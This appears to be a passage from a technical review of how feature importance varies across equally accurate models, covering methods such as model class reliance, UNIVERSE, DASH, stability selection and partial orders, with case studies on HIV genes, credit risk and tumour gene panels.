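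Exact substitutes violate this assumption. If the true function is $2X_1$ and $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$, the model $2X_2$ has the same loss, but the importances of the two features are swapped. If the near-optimal models are spread evenly over $b$ from 0 to 2, the median reliance is 2 for both features, although the true function has a reliance of 8 on $X_1$ and 0 on $X_2$. Recording $X_2$ in ten ways would also shift the distribution, as it shifts selection frequencies.

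In simulations with four known processes, the method separated relevant from irrelevant features perfectly, as did four of the competing methods. A harder test used one training dataset to predict the range of the true function's reliance on each feature in 500 new datasets. The new values fell inside the predicted range 95% of the time, while each competing method missed almost every time for at least one feature. The method's intervals were also more consistent across 50 independent datasets from each process. In the processes with noise, their median overlap was 0.69 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.55 for model class reliance and for clouds. None of the four processes contains substitute features, so these tests do not show how the method handles them.

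Donnelly and colleagues also used it to look for genes linked to high levels of HIV RNA in infected human cells. They analysed 14,614 cells from two donors with sparse decision trees and 100 candidate variables. The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with an importance above zero in 78.4% of the distribution. No earlier work had connected this gene with HIV, but it can activate a protein complex that regulates HIV, which is a plausible mechanism for the link.

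In 96.2% of bootstrap samples, the range for the gene included zero, so at least one near-optimal tree did not depend on it. This counts against their claim that good models need the gene, for which they treat the 78.4% as strong evidence. That figure does show that the gene is useful to most good trees, which is a sound reason to study it in the laboratory.

### Features that nobody measured

All these methods consider only the features in the dataset, but an unmeasured feature could make a measured one unnecessary. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNIVERSE, a method that widens the range of reliance to allow for this.

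Suppose a lender wants to know how important a credit score is for predicting default, but has no data on income. For each level of income, the best possible prediction depends only on the measured features, so there is one sub-model per level. The lender assumes that each sub-model would have a loss of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{unobs}}$ when applied to everyone in the data. If the model class includes the sub-models, they all belong to the Rashomon set with that loss limit, and the range of reliance on the credit score across the set includes each sub-model's reliance.

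The true function uses each sub-model only for people at the matching income level, where its reliance on the credit score may differ. The analyst therefore assumes a limit $\tau$ on this difference and extends the range by $\tau$ at each end. The method also raises the loss limit to allow for sampling error and for the penalty on large models. With classification error as the loss, 10,000 models in the set and 90% confidence, the sampling adjustment is 7.6 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 2.4 points for 10,000 cases.

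To test the method, Donnelly and colleagues split each of four real datasets in half, generated the outcomes in each half from a different decision tree, and hid which half a case came from. The ranges contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, as intended, but some fell short of that target without the adjustments. However, they gave the method the correct values of $\varepsilon_{\text{unobs}}$ and $\tau$, which analysts of real data would have to guess.

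In a case study of credit risk, every near-optimal tree relied on the External Risk Estimate, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies. The best tree had an error rate of 29%. If the analyst raises the error limit to 32%, some trees within it do not rely on the score, even with $\tau=0$. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other features could easily replace it. The calculation shows that the score's importance is not robust to missing features, but not that a suitable replacement exists.

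UNIVERSE estimates how important a feature is to the best prediction possible from measured and unmeasured features together, but this importance is still not a causal effect. Fisher and colleagues prove a link between reliance and causation for a treatment that patients either receive or do not. If the measured features account for everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and every kind of patient includes both treated and untreated people, then the true function's reliance on the treatment depends on the average effect and on how much the effect varies between patients. Reliance on a treatment that helps some patients and harms others can therefore be high even if the average effect is zero.

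### The choice of tolerance

For uncorrelated features with variance 1, *Variable Importance Clouds* derives the exact range for linear models. If the best model has a coefficient of $\beta$ and a squared error of $L^*$, reliance as a difference lies within

$$2\beta^2\pm 2|\beta|\sqrt{\varepsilon L^*}.$$

The width grows with the square root of the tolerance, so quadrupling the tolerance doubles it. The lower bound reaches zero once $\varepsilon L^*$ is at least $\beta^2$. With a squared error of 1 and a tolerance of 10%, this happens for a feature with a coefficient of 0.3, even if it has no substitute. A lower bound of zero can therefore mean either that a feature is replaceable or that its contribution is smaller than the tolerance.

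Fisher and colleagues justify a fixed tolerance by arguing that near-optimal models represent what different analysts might reasonably produce if they processed the data or chose features differently. They also describe a tolerance based on statistical uncertainty. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, a tolerance of about $3.84/(2n)$ gives a standard 95% interval for a property of the best model. With 1,000 cases and noise of variance 1, this allows the squared error to rise by only about 0.4%.

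These two tolerances can lead to opposite conclusions. At a correlation of 0.99 in the example above, a 10% tolerance gives $X_1$ a range of 0 to 36. A tolerance of 0.4% gives it roughly 4.9 to 11.9, and $X_2$ only 0 to 0.4. A scientist who wants to know which feature the best model uses needs the smaller tolerance, while a hospital that would accept a 10% higher error to avoid an expensive test needs the larger one.

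### The choice of model class

Model class reliance depends on which models the analyst allows, but not on the training algorithm. In the coin-flip example, a decision tree can replace $A$ with $B$ without increasing its error, so the lower bound for $A$ is zero. A linear model that drops $A$ has a 2.7% higher squared error, so at a tolerance of 1% the lower bound for linear models is above zero. Importance also differed between model classes in the real reoffending data from *Variable Importance Clouds*, where gender was the least important of four features for logistic regressions, but more important than age for trees.

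Fisher and colleagues argue that the model class only has to contain a near-optimal model with the same reliance as the true function, not the true function itself. They tested this by fitting linear models to increasingly curved relations. At moderate curvature, when ordinary bootstrap intervals were starting to fail, their intervals still contained the true reliance at least 95% of the time, but were typically two to four times as wide. With stronger curvature both methods failed, and more data generally made the failures worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

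Another response is to search several model classes at once. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) do this by treating the type of model as one more setting to vary. Their algorithm predicts which settings will give a near-optimal model, so it does not have to train a model for every setting. They found that feature importance can vary substantially between classes, and they question the common practice of interpreting data through only one class.

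Their set contains only models that the training procedures produce, which can hide substitutes. Ridge regression splits credit equally between exact copies, so varying its penalty within a 10% tolerance gives each copy in the example a reliance between 1.95 and 2. But equally good linear models have reliances from 0 to 8. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) studies regularized linear models and finds that the admissible explanations form an ordered path. The penalty values an analyst tries determine where on this path the reported explanation falls.

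### The choice of importance measure

When two features are exact copies, conditional reliance on each is always zero, but ordinary reliance can be higher. Switching from ordinary to conditional reliance can therefore change the result from "some good models rely on this feature heavily" to "no good model relies on it", even though the data and models are the same. Donnelly and colleagues let the user choose between the two, recommending conditional reliance for measuring a feature's unique information and ordinary reliance for measuring its importance regardless of what the other features contain.

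*Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) uses a single number to measure how easily someone could pick a near-optimal model to suit a preferred explanation. For each feature, it finds the share of near-optimal models that rank the feature among their top $k$, then subtracts the largest share from 1. A result of 0 means that all the models have at least one top-$k$ feature in common. An analyst may still be able to manipulate the explanation without losing accuracy, although the paper concludes otherwise. For example, if every model ranks texture among its top five but the models disagree about the other four, the index is 0, and an analyst can still choose which four to report. The index's maximum also depends on the choice of $k$. The largest share cannot be below $k$ divided by the number of features, so with 30 features the index cannot exceed 0.83 for $k=5$ or 0.67 for $k=10$.

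## Averaging importance scores and reporting one list

Importance ranges show how much near-optimal models differ, but they are hard to act on. A laboratory has to decide which genes to test next, and a journal article usually has room for one ranked list. Analysts can reduce many models to one report by averaging the scores, keeping the features that many models select, or keeping only the comparisons on which all near-optimal models agree.

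### Three reports from the same four models

Suppose four near-optimal models all put one patient's risk of malignancy 16 percentage points above the average. With invented numbers, their SHAP values in percentage points are:

| | Perimeter | Area | Texture | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
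| Average | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Share of models with the feature in their top two | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

If an analyst averages the scores and reports the top two features, the list will be perimeter and area. Those are not the top two features in any of the models. The two are substitutes for each other, and the list omits texture, which every model uses.

Another analyst keeps the features that rank in the top two in at least 60% of the models. Only texture qualifies, although nuclear size contributes more than texture in every model.

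A third analyst keeps only comparisons that hold in all four models, and can report only that texture contributes more than smoothness. This leaves out size. The result is also fragile, because a fifth near-optimal model with 2 points for texture and 3 for smoothness would remove the comparison, while the averages would barely change, to 4 for texture and 1.8 for smoothness.

The three reports agree if the analyst first adds the scores for perimeter and area into one score for size. Size then contributes 10 points in every model, followed by texture and then smoothness. But the analyst has to know that perimeter and area are substitutes, and the combined score doesn't show which of them each model uses.

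### Averaging with DASH

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* proposes a method called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which works as follows:

1. Train 200 boosted-tree models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree can use only 10% to 50% of the features, so different trees have to use different members of a correlated group.
2. Discard the models whose validation score is not within a set tolerance of the best.
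3. Start with the best model and add others one at a time, up to 30, each time choosing the model whose use of features is least like that of any model already chosen.
4. Compute SHAP values for each chosen model on separate cases, and average them.
5. For each feature, divide the spread of its SHAP values across models by its average importance. A high ratio for an important feature suggests that it belongs to a correlated group.

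Averaging importance scores over many models gives symmetric features nearly equal scores. Suppose two features play the same role in the data, and the training procedure isn't biased toward either. A run that gives them scores of 9 and 1 is then as likely as a run that gives them 1 and 9. Their expected scores are therefore equal, and their averages approach this common value as the number of models grows.

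The averages are exactly equal only if each feature is ahead equally often, as in the table. If an analyst drew 25 models at random from the table's four types, the averages for perimeter and area would typically differ by about 1.8 points, which could be mistaken for a real ranking. Caraker and colleagues therefore report two features as tied if their average scores differ by less than 1.96 standard errors.

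For features that are not symmetric, the number of models needed depends on the gap and the noise. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two expected scores, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation, from model to model, of the difference between the scores. Over $M$ models, the average difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt M$. If it is roughly normal, the chance of getting the order wrong is

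$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt M}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 5% when

$$M\approx 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of models needed. In the breast-cancer data, the gap between worst perimeter and worst area is about 0.15 standard deviations, which requires about 120 models. Caraker and colleagues treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude guide. The formula predicts that 50 models would still get this pair wrong 14% of the time, but in their test the errors had disappeared by 50 models.

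Averaging over more models can make the order of two features reliable without making it informative. In the table, perimeter averages 0.5 points more than texture, with $\sigma=4.6$, so it would take about 225 models to order the two reliably. Texture would still score higher than perimeter in about half of the individual models.

DASH makes rankings much more reproducible, mostly because it averages over independently trained models. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, DASH and a plain average of 30 models that differed only in random seed both scored 0.977 for consistency over repeated runs. On the breast-cancer data, DASH scored 0.925, compared with about 0.86 for the plain average and 0.376 for a single tuned model.

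The breast-cancer test used the same patients every time, so it doesn't show whether a new sample would give the same ranking. A separate simulation varied both the data and the training seed. Compared with a single tuned model, DASH reduced the variation due to the seed by 86%, but the variation due to the data by only 31%. DASH also spreads credit within correlated groups partly by design, since it stops trees from always using the same feature. An equal split in its output is therefore weak evidence that the features matter equally in the world.

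### Keeping features that a method selects often

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, run a selection method such as the lasso on about 100 random halves of the data. For each penalty $\lambda$, they record the share of these runs that select feature $j$, written $\hat\Pi_j^\lambda$. They keep the feature if its highest share at any penalty reaches a threshold $\pi$, usually between 60% and 90%:

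$$\max_\lambda \hat\Pi_j^\lambda\ge\pi .$$

This protects against features that a method selects by luck. Let $p$ be the number of features, $q$ the average number that a half-sample selects at one or more of the penalties, and $V$ the number of noise features in the final list. Then

$$\mathbb E[V]\le\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

With 1,000 features, an average of 20 selected and a 90% threshold, the list contains at most 0.5 noise features on average. A 60% threshold raises the limit to 2. The proof assumes that the method is no worse than random guessing and that the noise features are statistically interchangeable in how it selects them.

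Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium, with 4,088 genes as features and vitamin production as the target. They shuffled all but six genes among the samples, which made the shuffled genes useless for prediction. A lasso with a penalty chosen by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. Stability selection ranked four of the six unshuffled genes above every shuffled gene.

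The guarantee limits false selections, but the list can still miss useful signals. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) shows how this can happen when features are substitutes for one another. The lasso splits its selections among them, as the near-optimal models did in the earlier example with ten measures of nuclear size, so none may reach the threshold. In a simulation with 200 cases, ten features were noisy measurements of one hidden signal. Any one of them would have predicted better than many weaker features that were selected more often. For most list sizes, stability selection predicted worse than the lasso alone.

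*Variable selection with error control* (2011) restates the guarantee in a way that fits this problem better, because its limit applies to features with a low probability of selection, whether or not they are noise. A feature's absence from the list then means the method rarely chose it, which can happen to a useful feature with many substitutes.

Faletto and Bien's remedy is to compute the group frequency introduced earlier, then combine the members of each frequently selected group into a weighted average and use it as a single feature. In their simulation, each stand-in has a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden signal. Because the stand-ins' errors are independent, a plain average of all ten has a correlation of 0.99 with the signal. Averaging improves predictions but requires ten measurements instead of one.

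### Keeping only unanimous comparisons

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, rank one feature above another only if every near-optimal model does. For a single prediction, they also leave out any feature if the models disagree about whether it raises or lowers the result. This gives a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs of features have no order. The ranking is always consistent, because if every model ranks A above B and B above C, every model also ranks A above C.

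They illustrate this with five neural networks trained on simulated data in which two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, play identical roles. For the case they examined, $x_2$ scored higher than $x_1$ in four of the five networks and also had the higher average score (4.65 versus 3.90). The remaining network had the second-lowest error. The partial order leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unranked relative to each other and places both above a third feature, $x_3$, which scored lower than both in all five networks.

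Five networks are a small sample of the near-optimal models, and a sixth might have given a different result for $x_3$. For some model classes, including linear models, Laberge and colleagues can check the entire Rashomon set. To compare two features, they subtract the higher-ranked feature's score from the lower-ranked feature's score and find the maximum difference over all near-optimal models. If that maximum is zero or less, they keep the comparison.

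Laberge and colleagues also prove that a partial order never contradicts the average when all the averaged models are within the tolerance. The partial order includes fewer comparisons than the average, and raising the tolerance removes more of them. They suggest plotting the share of remaining statements against the tolerance and choosing a point where a slightly higher tolerance would not remove many more.

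One study of house prices counted a model as near-optimal if its error was within $200 of the lowest, for houses worth roughly $50,000 to $500,000. In all the near-optimal models, the quality of materials and finish contributed most to the high predicted price of one expensive house. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage lowered the predicted price in the best model but not in other near-optimal models, so the study's explanation omits it. However, the researchers had removed one feature from each strongly correlated pair before fitting the models, so these comparisons don't cover the removed features.

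### Ten thousand models of the same tumours

The October 2026 version of *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* examines what averaging does to a list of genes. It uses data from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour and normal tissue samples. The study split the samples into training and test groups in 100 ways and fitted one logistic regression per split at each of 100 penalty strengths, giving 10,000 models. Each model used the 1,000 genes whose activity varied most.

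Strongly and weakly regularized models differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions under strong regularization and in none under weak regularization. CCK was in the top 50 in 2 divisions under strong regularization and in 87 under weak regularization. Within each division, all the models used the same patients, so the choice of patients cannot explain the difference.

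The study then simulated 50 analysts. Each trained 100 models, one for every combination of ten divisions of the data and ten penalties spread over a thousandfold range, then averaged the models' importance scores and reported the top 50 genes. On average, the reported list shared 41 genes with the most similar of the analyst's 100 models. The position of the penalty range largely determined which model was most similar. When the study shifted the range, the rank correlation between the range's centre and the most similar model's penalty was 0.92 across 350 simulated analysts.

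HMGCS2 appeared in none of the original 50 reports. Only one of the ten penalties was in the most strongly regularized part of the range, so the models that ranked the gene highly had little weight in the average. When the grid was centred on strong regularization, HMGCS2 appeared in more than 80% of reports.

This could change which experiments a laboratory runs. The study compared two grids whose centres differed by a factor of 1,000 and whose models differed in mean accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. It set aside 25 genes that were important at every penalty, then took the ten highest-ranked remaining genes from each report. On average, the two lists shared only 2.4 genes.

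Counting how often a gene recurs did not solve the problem. In the study, keeping only genes that were in the top 50 of at least 70% of an analyst's models removed all 11 genes specific to the strongest regularization. This rule pools models across all penalties, whereas Meinshausen and Bühlmann use each gene's highest frequency at any one penalty. Their rule would not dilute these genes' frequencies in the same way, but it still depends on the grid including a strong enough penalty.

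### Panels that match no fitted model

An averaged list can combine features that no single model ranks highly together, as happened with perimeter and area in the table. In the TCGA study, 43 of the 50 panels combined the genes specific to strong and weak regularization more fully than any of the 100 models used to build them. The study measured the accuracy of those models, but not of a model trained on a panel. To claim that a panel's 50 genes predict well together, an analyst would have to train a model on them and test it on new patients.

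The mismatch was larger in the study's second case, a reconstruction of a published method for predicting which tumours resist radiation. The study refitted the method on 20 resamples of 915 tumour samples, with 22,835 genes, and averaged the importance scores to produce a 50-gene panel. The refit closest to the panel had only 23 of those genes in its own top 50. On average, a panel gene was in the top 50 of 7.4 of the 20 refits, and none was in the top 50 of all 20.

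Refitting the model changed the top-50 list more than changing the test patients did. Two refits scored on the same 40 patients gave lists that shared about ten genes, while one refit scored on two separate groups of 40 patients gave lists that shared about 47. Lists from different refits differed by a similar amount on a second, independently processed version of the data.

The refits' AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.883 on different test groups, so some of the models may have been worse than others. The second case is therefore stronger evidence about instability under resampling than about equally good models. Keeping only genes that recurred in at least 70% of the refits left a panel of four, and a threshold of 90% usually left none. The list can be empty even when the genes contain signal, because genes that substitute for one another may split the selections between them.

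### When an average is the right summary

Averaging works well when the models differ only by random variation around a common pattern. On the TCGA data, boosted trees trained with different random seeds had very similar importance scores, so their average is a fair description of them all. Most neural networks also agreed with one another, but in 79 of the 100 divisions a group of two to seven networks had SHAP values largely opposite to those of the rest. A high mean similarity can hide such a small group, so an analyst should check the similarity of each pair of models before averaging.

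An average is also right when the question is about the training procedure. It estimates a feature's expected importance across runs, even if no individual run produces those scores.

Third, averaging the scores suits a system that averages the predictions of several models. Laberge and colleagues note that the average of the models' SHAP values is then exactly the SHAP explanation of the averaged prediction. For example, the models $2X_1$ and $2X_2$ average to $X_1+X_2$. When both features are one unit above average, the two models' SHAP values are (2, 0) and (0, 2). These average to (1, 1), which is correct for the combined model.

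This holds only if the analyst keeps the scores' signs and does not rescale them. The models $3X_1-X_2$ and $3X_2-X_1$ also average to $X_1+X_2$, but for the same case their absolute SHAP values average 2 for each feature, twice the combined model's value. The TCGA study rescaled each model's scores before averaging, as many analysts do, so its panels would not exactly describe even a combined model.

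### What to report for each purpose

An audit of one model should report that model's own scores. In the table, area has an average score of 5 points, but it contributed nothing to the prediction for a patient assessed by model 3. The auditor should identify the model version and the importance method, and score groups of related features as well as individual ones. If several models jointly make the decision, the auditor should explain their combined prediction. The auditor can also report an average over retrained models alongside the scores of the model in use, to show whether the ranking is likely to hold after the next update.

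Someone choosing which features to measure needs to compare feature subsets. In the table, perimeter with texture and area with texture are natural candidates, but someone following the averaged list would pay to measure perimeter and area. The scores come from models that had all four features, so they don't measure how well a pair would predict. The analyst should refit a model on each candidate subset and report the model's loss on new cases, the cost of measuring the subset, and the tolerance. If several inexpensive measurements of the same quantity are available, the candidates should include their average, since averaging can reduce error.

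If the list will serve as a scientific hypothesis, the report should show how the conclusions depend on the analysis. It should identify groups of features that may substitute for one another and the comparisons on which all near-optimal models agree, along with the tolerance and model class. It should also give the full penalty grid and show how the list changes with the sample and the penalty. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* recommends stating how much of an averaged panel appears in the closest fitted model and where that model lies on the grid. The analyst can compute both from the models already fitted.

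Features that matter in only some of the good models also belong in such a report, along with the conditions under which they appear. A researcher who saw only the averaged panel would have had no reason to investigate HMGCS2, for example. But the gene was less active in tumours than in normal tissue at 24 of the 30 collection sites studied, and more active at only two. Independent tissue studies have also found less of its protein in colorectal tumours. These findings support HMGCS2 as a marker of cancer, but they don't show that it affects the disease.
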